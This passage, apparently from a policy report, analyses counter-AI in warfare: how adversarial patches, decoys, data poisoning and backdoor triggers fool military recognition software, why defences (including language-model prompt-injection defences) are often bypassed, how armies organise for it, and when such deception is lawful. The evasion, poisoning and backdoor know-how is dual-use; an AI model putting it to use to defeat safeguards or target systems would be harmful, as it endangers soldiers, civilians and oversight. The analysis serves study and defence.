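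Patch defences have the same weakness. One of the eleven, LGS, looks for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, so an attacker can evade it with a smoother patch. Attackers also bypassed SAC easily. PAD held up best, partly because it relies on a large, complex model that makes it hard for an attacker to calculate gradients, though that obstacle may be temporary.

Defences for language models have done no better. In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences meant to stop prompt injections and similar attacks, and bypassed most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

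Software may soon be able to break defences by itself. In March 2025, the best AI agent in *AutoAdvExBench* broke 21 per cent of 51 real defences without human help, and AI agents have become far more capable since.

These tests give the attacker advantages that an enemy may lack, such as the defence's code and unlimited attempts. A defence that fails in the laboratory could still work for months in a drone whose software the enemy hasn't captured. But an army shouldn't count on that for long, since every lost drone may give the enemy a copy of the software.

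### Two sensors and one decoy

A second sensor can catch what the first one misses. Suppose a decoy fools a camera 30 per cent of the time and a radar 30 per cent of the time, and the army fires only if both report a target. If the errors are independent, the decoy succeeds

0.3 × 0.3 = 9%

of the time. But if the decoy has the right shape and also reflects radar well, the two sensors may be fooled on the same occasions, and it could succeed up to 30 per cent of the time.

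The rule for combining the sensors matters too. If the enemy can also hide a real vehicle from each sensor 30 per cent of the time, independent errors give these results:

| Rule | Decoys accepted | Real vehicles missed |
|---|---|---|
| Report a target only if both sensors detect it | 9% | 51% |
| Report a target if either sensor detects it | 51% | 9% |

With two sensors, the army can choose which kind of deception to resist, but neither simple rule resists both. Adding a third sensor and taking a majority vote would reduce both figures to about 22 per cent, again assuming the sensors' errors are independent.

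Sensors can easily fail together. Zhang and colleagues cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. It had cameras, radar and lidar, and two of the three failed to identify the woman, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. A majority vote among the sensors would therefore have been wrong. The software also changed its classification of her at least six times in 5.6 seconds, and each time it discarded the record of her movement. Uber later changed the software to keep that record.

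A better system tracks each object over time, even before it can identify the object. This makes some deceptions harder, because a patch then has to work from many angles and a decoy has to move convincingly. Tracking helps less with a parked launcher, which may not move for days whether it is real or a wooden decoy.

Some computed attacks can fool two types of sensor at once, although RAND's researchers wrote in 2022 that such attacks were limited to one. In 2021, Yulong Cao and colleagues designed the shape of a roadside object so that driving software using both a camera and lidar failed to detect it. The attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, and the object still worked when they 3D-printed it and recorded it with real sensors. In simulation, a car using Baidu's driving software hit it every time. In 2023, Xingxing Wei and colleagues made a patch that could hide a person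 from both a visible-light detector and a thermal one. Neither experiment involved a military system, but military robots and drones commonly combine cameras with lidar or thermal imagers.

### Noticing the unfamiliar

Software can also compare each input with the training data and warn the user when the input looks unusual. This would help against new paint as well as computed patterns. In a statistical comparison of RAND's speech recordings, those with added static, lower volume or a lower sampling rate were clearly different from normal ones, but the computed attack was much harder to distinguish. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner found something similar with images in 2017, when they evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

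False alarms are the other difficulty. War constantly produces unfamiliar scenes, so unfamiliarity is weak evidence of deception. If a drone sees 1,000 objects, 20 of them disguised, and its warning system flags 90 per cent of the disguised objects and 5 per cent of the rest, the system raises 67 warnings, of which 18 are right. If snow then makes 40 per cent of the ordinary objects look unusual enough to be flagged, the system raises 410 warnings, and still only 18 are right. An operator would probably switch it off.

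### People who trust the machine

A human reviewer can catch some deceptions that fool software. A person can see that a striped truck is a truck, and a computed patch may look to them like just a strange poster. But a wooden rocket launcher can fool both the person and the software, so human review helps much less against a good decoy.

People also tend to accept a machine's answer without checking it, which psychologists call automation bias. In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students do a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, students using it missed the problem 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65 per cent of the time, even though their instruments showed it was wrong. The students had less training than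 soldiers and much less at stake, so the exact rates may not apply to a targeting cell.

Training could reduce people's tendency to trust AI too much, or at least reveal it. In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reported an aircraft-identification experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, which suggested that people with a little knowledge of AI are the most likely to overtrust it. According to Defense One, the Chinese military's newspaper warned in April 2025 that commanders can become dependent on technology. The newspaper recommended adding deception to simulations and war games so that officers practise overruling bad advice, and later commentary said instructors should examine when and why officers overrule the software. These exercises also need cases where the software is right, because otherwise officers could pass by rejecting everything.

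### Retraining against repainting

Once an army knows about a trick, it can often retrain its model to handle it, as RAND did with radar reflectors. The army can send new software to every drone within hours, while its enemy has to repaint trucks one by one. Noticing the trick takes longer, because a successful disguise produces no alert and a missed truck may leave no trace except in video nobody has watched.

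Suppose that ten striped trucks a day pass Ukrainian drones undetected, and that analysts need to find five of them before they recognise the pattern. If they check 2 per cent of the video, they find one truck every five days and need 25 days. If they check 10 per cent, they need five days. Let the new model take another ten days to build and one to install, which is within the range RAND gives:

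| Share of video checked | Days until the new model is in use | Share of the time the paint works, if Russia changes it every 40 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36 | 90% |
| 10% | 16 | 40% |

In this example, checking more video helps more than faster retraining could. If analysts checked only 2 per cent of the video, cutting retraining time from ten days to five would still leave the paint working for 31 days out of 40. Russia could respond by changing the paint more often. A new pattern every 16 days would keep the paint working all the time against either schedule, but only if Russia could repaint its whole fleet that quickly and each new pattern defeated the latest model.

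An army could also keep spare models to replace any the enemy had copied. RAND tried a version of this on small images by dividing the training data among three models. Under an attack designed without access to them, the three models were right 10 to 12 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for a single model trained on all the data. Spare models therefore make sense mainly for an army that has plenty of data or good reason to think the enemy has its current model.

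### GARD, SABER and red teams

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has run two programmes on this problem. The first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), began because existing defences protected only against pre-defined attacks (DARPA, 2019). Its researchers built Armory, a testbed that runs defences against known attacks in repeatable scenarios, and improved a software library called the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (DARPA, 2021). By March 2024, the programme's defensive tools had gone to the Pentagon's AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). GARD made defences easier to test, but it didn't produce the general defence it was named for. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, published two years later, concludes that no defence yet combines practical robustness, provable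 guarantees and the ability to work with large models.

The second programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), is building a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. DARPA says the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown" because researchers have tested attacks mostly under well-controlled conditions. The test vehicles are a drone with visible-light and thermal cameras, and an off-road ground vehicle with cameras and lidar. The team must consider several sensors at once and will receive different amounts of information about its targets, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). Varying that information should help show how much secrecy protects a system, which RAND could test only on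 tiny pictures.

In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics reported that the defence company BAE Systems had received a $3.9 million SABER contract (*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*). SABER doesn't appear to have published any results yet.

A red team can prove that a weakness exists and show soldiers what it looks like when their system fails, but it can't prove that a system is safe. If 60 independent attempts at one kind of attack all fail, the true success rate of that attack is probably below 5 per cent. The tests don't measure the risk from attacks the team didn't think of. The Go program KataGo had played better than the best humans for years before researchers found the trick with the ring of stones.

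Red teams also need to try attacks themselves, since published success rates can be too high. Zhang and colleagues reproduced many academic attacks but not others, and suspected that some published examples were cherry-picked.

The results of a red-team exercise also go out of date. SABER's first round of operational tests has four exercises over nine months, according to AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics. An army that retrains its drones every month would replace the model about nine times in that period, so it would need a smaller set of attacks to repeat after every update.

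## How are armed forces organising for counter-AI?

China has published a detailed scheme for attacking an enemy's AI, while Ukraine and Russia have the most practice at deceiving each other's weapons. The United States has long-standing doctrine on deception and newer offices that protect its own AI, but the two developed separately.

### China's three targets

In May 2025 PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), described how to "break intelligence". As Singer and Graham summarise the scheme, an attack should hit an AI system's data, algorithms and computing power, preferably all at once:

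| Target | Methods | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Junk data, corrupted examples, and coatings or emitters that copy another vehicle's radar, heat and visual signatures, even its engine vibration | The system draws conclusions from a false picture |
| Algorithms | Inputs crafted to exploit weak points, and disrupted "reward" signals | The system makes errors or searches in vain |
| Computing power | Physical and cyber attacks on data centres and links ("hard kill"), or floods of electromagnetic noise ("soft kill") | The system slows down or stops |

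Some systems learn which actions work from a score called a reward. Most stop receiving rewards when training ends, so an enemy would have to corrupt them during training or find a system that keeps learning in the field. Flooding a receiver with signals is simpler. If it can classify 1,000 a second and 10,000 arrive, it has to ignore nine out of ten or fall further behind. Combining the attacks makes sense because an army that notices false data can retrain its models only if it still has the computers it needs.

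The three targets began as things China wanted for itself. In February 2020, PLA Daily (解放军报) urged the military to build advantages in data, computing power and algorithms. That May, another article in the newspaper warned that algorithms were still vulnerable to "toxic data" and that breaking into a potential enemy's systems was normal in war. Kunertova's study for NATO uses the same three parts. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University researcher, had made the three terms familiar in Washington in August 2020, so the shared terms aren't evidence that either side copied the other.

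PLA Daily is an official newspaper, but its articles aren't orders. China has no official definition even of "intelligentized warfare", its term for war built around AI, according to Toyo Keizai Online's *中国軍が猛進する｢智能化戦争｣*. The 2019 defence white paper used the term without defining it, and the best-known definition comes from a professor at the PLA's National Defence University. Classifications of counter-AI methods also vary. A 2024 study by PLA researchers, cited by Singer and Graham, classes data pollution as a soft-kill method, whereas the newspaper puts it under attacks on data. The PLA keeps its operating rules secret, so outsiders can't check whether they include the newspaper's scheme.

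### Deceiving a commander or a machine

The US military's published deception doctrine, a 2017 joint manual, defines military deception as misleading enemy decision-makers so that they act, or fail to act, in a way that helps one's own mission. Planners first decide what they want the enemy commander to do, then work out what he would have to believe to do it, and what he would have to see to believe it. They call the sensors and analysts that carry information to him "conduits".

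Recognition software fits this framework as another conduit if a commander still makes the decision. When a drone selects its own target, there is no commander's belief to plan for, only the drone's input and its action. War on the Rocks' *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* therefore argues that doctrine should cover the whole automated chain of sensing and classification as well as the commander. The article also supports another officer's complaint that doctrine has a gap at squad, platoon and company level, the units that drones hunt most often.

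Senior US naval officers have made it a priority to disrupt the enemy's entire network of sensors, communications and targeting. The Atlantic Council's *Information fires* argues that American doctrine, organisation and purchasing are too slow for this. The officers' priority is broader than counter-AI but gives planners an official reason to work on it.

More specific American proposals remain commentary. The opinion article in C4ISRNET calls for a doctrine of AI countermeasures and suggests looking for flaws using Conway's law, the observation that organisations build systems that mirror their own structure. If two Chinese departments barely talk to each other, for example, the software connecting their systems might be a good place to look. The article also proposes exploiting the biases of enemy leaders. RAND researchers recommend new AI tools for deceiving AI-enabled sensors, according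 to Homeland Security Newswire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*.

Smaller countries have an obvious interest in breaking AI they can't match. In an essay in The Forge, Arif calls Australia's military AI effort "cautious, ad-hoc, unfocused" and proposes that the country specialise in counter-AI. Her two concepts, Data Deserts and Inverse Logic, target AI's dependence on data and on predictable behaviour. She also writes that the United States "spent and allocated around $875 billion on AI" in 2022, but a table in the same essay puts total US defence spending that year at $767 billion and pledged military research spending on AI at no more than $2.5 billion a year. Her argument doesn't depend on the $875 billion figure. An article in Taiwan's naval journal (2026) similarly urges the navy to develop counter-AI methods, including polluted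 data and tactical decoys, but neither text is government policy.

### Exercises with decoys

The Zhurihe exercise shows how the PLA wants such a deception to work. In Chinese exercises, Red is the home side and Blue plays the enemy. The Red commander set out decoy guns and "professional stand-ins" that copied the signatures of units and troops. When Blue's artillery fired at them, it revealed its positions. According to Singer and Graham, Blue was preparing to move when exercise control stopped the action and announced that Red had already destroyed more than half of Blue's fire units.

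The trap was clever, but it is weak evidence about AI. Singer and Graham write that it fooled Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting, but don't report how many decoys there were, how many Blue ignored, or whether an officer would have chosen the same targets without software. The losses were also simulated. The War Zone's *When You Get "Killed" In A Chinese Wargame Smoke Pops Out* describes soldiers at Zhurihe wearing helmets with laser-tag sensors and smoke canisters that go off when they are hit. A laser can't imitate a shell fired over a hill, so the figure of "more than half" depends on how exercise control calculated the effect of artillery.

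A US brigade has set almost the same trap. The War Zone's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* reports that the 3rd Brigade of the 10th Mountain Division combined inflatable guns with false radio signals and lured its opponents into exposing themselves by attacking.

Project Flytrap, a US Army effort in Europe, mainly tests ways to stop drones, but soldiers are also practising deception with them. Colonel Timothy Price, who commands the 2nd Cavalry Regiment, described two ideas at an Army association conference, according to Krechmarovskyi on the Ukrainian site Komentari. Small drones can fly towards the enemy to provoke crews into switching on radars or jammers, which reveals their positions. Unmanned ground vehicles can carry transmitters that imitate a unit's electronic signals to make the enemy expect an attack in the wrong place.

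The first idea leaves a radar crew with two bad options, since a radar that stays off can't track the drone. The second could mislead software that sorts intercepted signals and maps enemy units, unless a drone or satellite checks the same place. Krechmarovskyi reports no results for either.

### Training against one's own machines

The PLA also trains its people to resist deception. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its drills, so pilots had to tell them apart. Singer and Graham do not report how well the pilots did.

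Its recommended training in overruling AI stems partly from a worry that commanders will amplify biases in the AI's training data. Later commentary called for "cognitive consistency" between officer and machine. That could conflict with teaching officers to disagree with the machine when it is wrong, unless consistency means only that they understand how it reaches its answers. Newer guidance also sets rules for how units collect, label and track data, and performance scores are based partly on these rules. With good records, a unit could trace a false target back to the sensor or label that caused it.

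A more recent report shows how little an outsider can learn from such training. In PLA Daily's *用好AI为战斗力赋能*, Zhang, Li and Mao (2026) describe a visit to an unnamed brigade of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles. Its soldiers faced an AI-driven opponent in a simulator linked to real troops. They tried to jam an approaching drone, but the exercise staff said it was resistant to jamming, so the soldiers had to prepare to shoot it down. The software then showed which teams had reacted slowly.

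The reporters write that training improved, but give no before-and-after figures for reaction times or hits. The drill also tested defence against a drone rather than deception of its software. The most credible detail is that soldiers had often felt the earlier simulator was like playing a video game, since an official newspaper has little reason to invent that complaint.

### Adapting without a manual

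Front-line troops in Ukraine can learn within minutes whether a deception works. On the night of 5 January 2025, a soldier in a command post at Pokrovsk pretended over the radio to be calling from a trench that either side might have held. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers leaving a bunker there to check, with an unarmed person who was apparently their prisoner. This revealed that Russia held the trench.

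The soldier, who tells this story in War on the Rocks, now runs a company that develops decoys, so he has a financial interest in military deception. But he writes that the reaction he saw was a human one, and that the effect on automated classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result".

Two Russian soldiers in a volunteer drone unit said that Ukraine displays false targets along the Dnipro, such as observation equipment under rubbish, while it hides real armour in factory hangars at Nikopol, according to the Russian site Life.ru. They said drones had to break through the hangar gates twice to reach the armour, and that spotting such tricks takes constant reconnaissance. The claim serves Russia, but it is plausible that the deception forces its units to make extra drone flights.

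Russia developed both its striped trucks and its successively larger antennas by changing something, watching the enemy's response and changing it again. This process is fast because the people who need the trick can try it themselves. It is also wasteful, because a crew that paints a truck doesn't know whether another unit tested the same pattern last month and lost trucks.

### What publications prove about capability

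An article shows that its author has thought of an attack, and several years of similar articles suggest that the military takes the idea seriously, but none of this proves that anyone has built the equipment, tested it against a realistic copy of an American system or trained enough people to use it. RAND (2026) assessed the PLA's adoption of AI from PLA publications and statements up to mid-2025. Such a study can trace the priorities and problems that the PLA discusses openly, but it will miss successful secret programmes and may mistake ambitions for capabilities. In the PLA's own press, *军规先于算法* (PLA Daily, 2026) warns that technical advantages don't automatically become fighting power, because muskets and tanks changed war only together with new organisation, tactics and command.

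Purchasing records are a little better as evidence, because they show what units want. Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown University reviewed more than 9,000 Chinese military requests, according to United Daily News' *軍事AI實戰*. But a request doesn't show that anything was delivered, and the systems requested are more for using AI than for deceiving it. Singer and Graham also list Chinese companies that sell counter-AI products, including camouflage against several kinds of sensor and a full-size inflatable radar vehicle with moving parts. These companies advertise to many customers, so their catalogues don't show what the PLA has bought.

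According to the same Taiwanese article, the PLA lacks combat experience and can't collect images and radar signatures of secret foreign equipment from the internet. This could also hamper the PLA's efforts to deceive American AI, since it needs a good substitute for the American model to test its decoys on.

The strongest evidence is activity that outsiders can observe. Since August 2025, a large Chinese military drone has made at least 23 flights while broadcasting other aircraft's identities, according to a Reuters investigation relayed by ETtoday (2026). These included the identities of a British Typhoon fighter and a Belarusian cargo plane that was in the air at the time. Most flights left Hainan and headed east over the South China Sea.

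This real deception, repeated over months, adds false data to a source many tracking systems use. Analysts told Reuters that it might not fool military radar but could waste an opponent's time. Its purpose is still unconfirmed, and nobody has shown that it misled software or an officer.

### Who is responsible?

Suppose an army wants to fake a brigade headquarters to fool an enemy's targeting system. Engineers set up the tents and vehicles, and an electronic warfare unit transmits the radio traffic. Intelligence officers find out which sensors the enemy uses, and cyber operators may obtain a copy of its model. A data scientist tests pictures of the site on that copy. A deception planner has to make sure all of these parts are consistent with each other.

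These people usually work for different commanders under different secrecy rules. An intelligence agency may refuse to share a stolen model because using it could reveal the theft. A jamming unit that hasn't heard about the plan may drown out the false radio traffic.

Writers on counter-AI tend to assign it to the branch they know. Conti, a military lawyer writing for the Lieber Institute, wants enemy training data to be poisoned under the US law on covert action, which normally means that an intelligence agency acts with the president's approval. Kurtz (2025), in *AI Hacking*, published by a US defence cyber-security centre, treats AI systems as cyber targets. In China, Zhang, Deng and Li (2022), one of whom is from an electronic countermeasures college, discuss the AI era in terms of network and electronic warfare.

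Responsibility for defending AI systems is also divided. The former CIA official in The Cipher Brief writes that many organisations keep AI developers apart from security teams, and that few people understand both fields. In the United States, the National Security Agency set up an AI Security Center in 2023, while the Pentagon's AI office received the tools from DARPA's GARD programme and a separate office oversees operational testing. In 2024 the Army announced two initiatives, Break AI and Counter AI, to test its systems and protect them from attack. In December 2025 it announced a career field for AI officers. Their main job is to build and run the Army's AI, which is useful preparation for attacking an adversary's AI, although the work is different.

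In 2024 Britain announced a Laboratory for AI Security Research, with intelligence, defence and university partners. In 2025 it announced a single command for cyber and electromagnetic operations. This should make it easier to coordinate a false radio network with a cyber operation, but units in the field are still responsible for decoys and camouflage.

### A separate specialty, or a skill for everyone?

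The best argument for a separate specialty is that some of the work is rare and depends on knowledge built up over time. Someone has to extract a model from a captured drone, test deceptions against it and notice when the enemy updates it. An infantry officer who spends two years learning this and then changes posts takes that knowledge with them. Specialists with their own career path can stay in the job, and commanders know whom to call.

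Electronic warfare shows the risk of not having a dedicated specialty. The US Army let its electronic warfare skills decline after the Cold War and had to borrow Navy specialists in Iraq in 2006 to help jam roadside bombs. It created an electronic warfare career field in 2009, then merged it into its cyber branch in 2018. A specialty can therefore rebuild a neglected skill, but it may not stay separate.

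The argument for teaching counter-AI skills to every unit is that specialists are too few and can't arrive fast enough. If an army has 600 companies and 60 specialists, each specialist has to cover ten companies, and drones can attack before that person arrives. Every crew therefore has to know how to hide heat, limit radio use and place a decoy. The PLA has a tradition of teaching such skills to the whole force. Its "three attacks, three defences" formula originally covered attacking tanks, aircraft and airborne troops, and defending against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It later added attacking stealth aircraft and defending against precision strikes. PLA Daily's *重视反无人“三打三防”训练* (2026) calls for a version against drones.

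A small central team working with trained crews looks better than either alone. The team would hold captured enemy models and test paint, decoys and signals against them. Crews would receive simple instructions and report what happened. They wouldn't need to know which flaw in the enemy's model a pattern exploits, so a captured soldier couldn't reveal it.

The team would also need a confidential register of its own side's decoys. Without one, friendly drones could waste weapons on them.

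## When is deceiving a military AI lawful?

Deceiving a military AI is usually lawful because the law of armed conflict lets armies hide, bluff and mislead each other. Striped trucks, inflatable launchers and false radio traffic generally break no rule. A deception can become unlawful if it relies on a false claim to the protection the law gives civilians, the wounded or medical staff, or if it sends weapons towards civilians. Both conditions are harder to judge when the deception works on software.

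### Perfidy and ruses

The main treaty rule is Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. Perfidy means leading an adversary to trust that the law protects them, or obliges them to protect someone else, with the intent to betray that trust. The article's examples are pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian, and misusing the signs or uniforms of the United Nations or a neutral state. The article permits ruses, such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation.

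The rule is narrower than the everyday meaning of treachery. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, the false claim has to concern a protection found in the law of armed conflict, and damage to property alone isn't enough to break the rule. So soldiers who pose as civilians to get close to an unmanned vehicle and blow it up don't break Article 37, though they may break other rules.

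Russia, Ukraine and China have joined the Protocol, but the United States, Israel and Iran haven't. Customary law still binds those three. It grows out of what states do in the belief that the law requires it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published a study of customary law in 2005. Its chapter *Deception (Rules 57–65)* (2012) concludes that armies may use ruses in civil wars as well as wars between states, as long as the ruses break no other rule. The study also concludes that the ban on perfidy applies in both kinds of war, as *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* explains.

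States disagree about whether the ban on perfidy covers capture. The ICRC includes capture in the customary ban, while the US military's manual covers only killing and wounding. The statute of the International Criminal Court also leaves capture out, according to the Case Matrix Network. In 2008, Colombian soldiers posing as aid workers freed 15 hostages and captured two guerrillas. Few governments objected, which fits the narrower view, though they may have held back only because they welcomed the rescue.

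### Emblems and uniforms

One of the Colombian soldiers wore a red cross, and the country's president later apologised for it. Article 38 of the Protocol bans improper use of that emblem or the white flag, even if nobody suffers harm. Price (2020), a US Marine Corps lawyer, describes a force that sends a few soldiers forward under a white flag only to delay the enemy. The force has misused the flag even though it hasn't killed anyone by perfidy.

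A separate rule, Article 39, bans wearing enemy uniforms during an attack or to shield or assist military operations. The United States accepts only a ban on fighting in them. In 1947 a US military court acquitted the German officer Otto Skorzeny, whose men had worn American uniforms behind the lines in the Ardennes. Armies may use enemy passwords and codes, however, because each side is responsible for guarding its own.

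A pattern that makes a drone classify an enemy tank as friendly falls somewhere between a stolen password and a false flag. It works more like the password, since nobody sees a false marking, but it has the effect of a false flag.

### Three patterns on a tank

A pattern that makes a tank unrecognisable to software is camouflage. It is lawful even if the tank then ambushes someone, because the crew has not claimed any legal protection.

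Now suppose the pattern makes the software label the tank a school bus, though anyone looking at the picture still sees a tank. If the crew uses the pattern only to escape, it hasn't broken Article 37, because it hasn't killed, injured or captured anyone. If it uses the pattern to drive up to enemy troops and open fire, the answer depends on what the operator believed. An operator who sees "school bus" on a map and holds fire has been deceived in the ordinary way. But if the software drops the object from its list, the operator never forms any belief about it, and the case depends on whether deceiving the software is enough to break Article 37.

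Kwik notes in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024) that the crew may also not know which label the software gives the tank. That makes it hard to show that they meant to abuse civilian status. An army that has tested its patterns on a captured model can't claim ignorance, but it can avoid the problem by choosing a pattern that the model labels as a rock.

A third pattern makes the software detect a red cross where people see only blotches. Article 38 bans misuse of the emblem even when it causes no death or injury, but this pattern doesn't look like the emblem to people. Price suggests extending the rule to images meant to look like the emblem to a machine, which implies that the present rule may not cover them. Experts have disagreed on a similar question, whether an email from a false "@icrc.org" address misuses the emblem.

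The law is clearer on electronic signals, because Article 38 also covers the radio and electronic signals that the Protocol provides for identifying medical transport. An army that fakes one of these signals breaks the rule whether a person or a computer receives it. If the army instead transmits meaningless noise that the enemy's software associates with ambulances, it is again unclear whether it has broken the rule.

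An army could also make the enemy's software detect dozens of civilians who aren't there, so that they call off a strike. Kwik's first instinct is that this isn't the crime of using human shields, because it puts no real civilian in danger, though he thinks lawyers could reasonably argue either way.

### Can anyone invite a machine's confidence?

Price makes the best argument that only people can be victims of perfidy. He starts with a case from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert handbook on the law of cyber operations. An enemy sends malware disguised as a manufacturer's update to the pacemakers of defence officials, and some of the officials die. Most of the handbook's experts called this perfidy. A minority disagreed because confidence "presupposes human involvement", and Price sides with them.

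Price relies first on the wording of Article 37, which he reads as referring to an adversary who can believe something and be killed, whereas a computer only carries out its program. The US law on military commissions and the International Criminal Court's definition of the crime both require the deceiver to invite the confidence of "one or more persons". He also argues that the rule exists so that enemies can still trust an offer to surrender or negotiate, and so that soldiers who spare civilians don't die for it. In his view, tricking a computer damages neither kind of trust, and armies should guard their computers as they guard their passwords.

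Price admits that this produces an odd result. The killing is perfidy if the official has to tap "accept" before the pacemaker installs the update, but not if the pacemaker accepts the update automatically, although the official dies in the same way.

The strongest case for the other side comes from Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei, in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026). They imagine a convoy of unmanned vehicles that transmits humanitarian codes. The defenders' AI classifies it as medical, and their weapons hold fire. The convoy then launches attack drones and kills people. White, Kwik and Velenczei would ask whether the false signal made the target behave as the law requires, regardless of whether the target was a mind or a program.

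Their main reason is what they call a compliance paradox. An army that programs its weapons to spare ambulances makes those weapons easier to trick. If the law allowed enemies to exploit this, armies would have an incentive to remove the instruction, and wounded people would suffer as a result.

Two of the three writers had previously leaned the other way. In 2024 Kwik preferred the view that nobody can fool a machine, because it only executes its programming. Velenczei's *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* (2025) called an autonomous system's capacity to be deceived under Article 37 "highly limited, if not impossible", though she noted that the law might need to change.

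The two sides are partly arguing about different machines. A pacemaker checks whether an update looks genuine but doesn't determine whether anyone has legal protection, so Price's comparison with passwords fits it well. A weapon programmed not to fire on ambulances does apply a legal protection, on behalf of a commander who relies on the signal. The deceiver could be inviting that commander's confidence, even if the commander never sees the convoy.

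For weapons of this kind, the functional reading is more persuasive as a rule for armies. It is a less safe basis for convicting an individual, because criminal courts are supposed to read the definition of a crime strictly, and this one refers to persons. Price's alternative, a wider rule on emblems, would cover the false red cross but not the false school bus, because ordinary civilians have no emblem.

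### Decoys near homes

A decoy is lawful, but the law limits where an army can put it. Article 57 of the Protocol requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. Article 58 requires each side to keep military objectives away from densely populated areas as far as feasible, and to take other necessary precautions for civilians under its control. A plywood launcher may not be a military objective, but an army that expects the enemy to bomb it must still take those other precautions. An army that puts the launcher in a car park between apartment blocks, when an empty field would have worked as well, has probably broken that duty. In the Second World War, Britain lit its decoy fires in open country.

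Britain also fed Germany false reports that drew bombs away from their intended targets and onto civilian neighbourhoods. Kwik presumes that the aim was to protect military targets, not to destroy homes. The Protocol didn't exist then, and lawyers disagree about how to treat such a deception today. The answer depends mainly on whether the deceiver has carried out an "attack", which the Protocol defines as an act of violence against the adversary. Only an attacker has to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage.

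The *Oslo Manual*, an expert handbook from 2020, addresses this for hackers who interfere with an enemy weapon. Kwik adapts its approach to counter-AI and goes further on one point:

| What the deceiver intends or expects | Who has the attacker's duties, in the *Oslo Manual* | Who has them, according to Kwik |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon will hit targets the deceiver has chosen | The deceiver | The deceiver |
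| The weapon will fire indiscriminately, as the deceiver intends | The deceiver | The deceiver |
| The weapon will foreseeably fire indiscriminately, though the deceiver doesn't intend it | The weapon's user, though the deceiver may breach the duties of care | The deceiver as well |

Kwik justifies the last row by arguing that even a careful user often can't detect a computed pattern before the weapon misfires. This argument is weaker for a wooden launcher, because the enemy can examine it with a second sensor. In Kwik's view, the user must still keep monitoring the weapon and testing its reliability.

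Deflecting a weapon without choosing a new target for it is probably not an attack. William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026) that the violence still comes from the side that fired. By this reasoning, Ukraine's Lima operators don't become the attackers when a spoofed Russian missile goes astray, although they still have to take care to spare civilians. Boothby leaves open who would be responsible if a deflected missile landed in a neighbouring country.

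### Poisoned data and civilian deaths

An army that corrupts an enemy's model so that the enemy's weapons will kill civilians is attacking those civilians. *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Kwik, Lieber Institute, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which insurgents hand out toy turtles at a market in an occupied town, and the occupier's sentry guns mistake the toys for rifles and shoot the people carrying them. The turtles deceive the model with a computed pattern instead of poisoning it, but the legal answer would be the same. Because the insurgents meant the guns to kill civilians, handing out the toys was itself an unlawful attack and possibly a war crime. The toy is based on a real 3D-printed turtle that Google's image classifier labelled a rifle with about 90 per cent confidence.

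Most poisoning would have a different aim, such as making drones miss tanks. If the corrupted drones later kill civilians, the poisoner's responsibility depends on what was foreseeable. Kwik thinks ordinary poisoning will rarely count as an attack, because the poisoner doesn't know when, where or even whether the enemy will use the model, and the enemy has time to test it. Making a model quicker to fire might still breach the duty of constant care. A backdoor is more likely to count as an attack, because the deceiver chooses when to show the trigger and can foresee the result of showing it beside, for example, a crowded market.

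Much of this work would happen in peacetime, when the law of armed conflict doesn't yet apply. In a proposal for covert poisoning published by the Lieber Institute, Conti would apply that law's principles anyway, as policy. He would corrupt only military systems and design any trigger to work only in clearly defined military situations. That would lower the risk to civilians, but a voluntary policy protects them less than a legal duty would.

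### Verifying targets when the enemy deceives

An attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the Protocol requires the attacker to presume that they are. The attacker still owes civilians these duties even if the enemy breaks the law by placing decoys beside homes.

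Decoys also affect the comparison of civilian harm with military advantage. In the earlier invented example, a detector reported 60 launchers, of which 18 were real. If each strike killed one civilian on average, firing at all 60 would kill about 3.3 civilians for every real launcher destroyed. If the army also checked targets for heat and the decoys were unheated, the figure would fall to about 1.5. The treaty doesn't specify how to account for the chance that a target is a decoy, but an army that knows most of its targets are decoys can't reasonably expect the full advantage from every strike.

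Attackers therefore have greater duties once a trick is known. Kwik writes that a commander who releases badly poisoned weapons could be responsible for an indiscriminate attack, but only if the commander could foresee and identify the deception. A commander can hardly call mannequins or wooden launchers unforeseeable after years of press reports about them. Article 36 requires states to review new weapons for legality, and White and his co-authors ask how those reviews should test for manipulated recognition software.

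### Missing state practice

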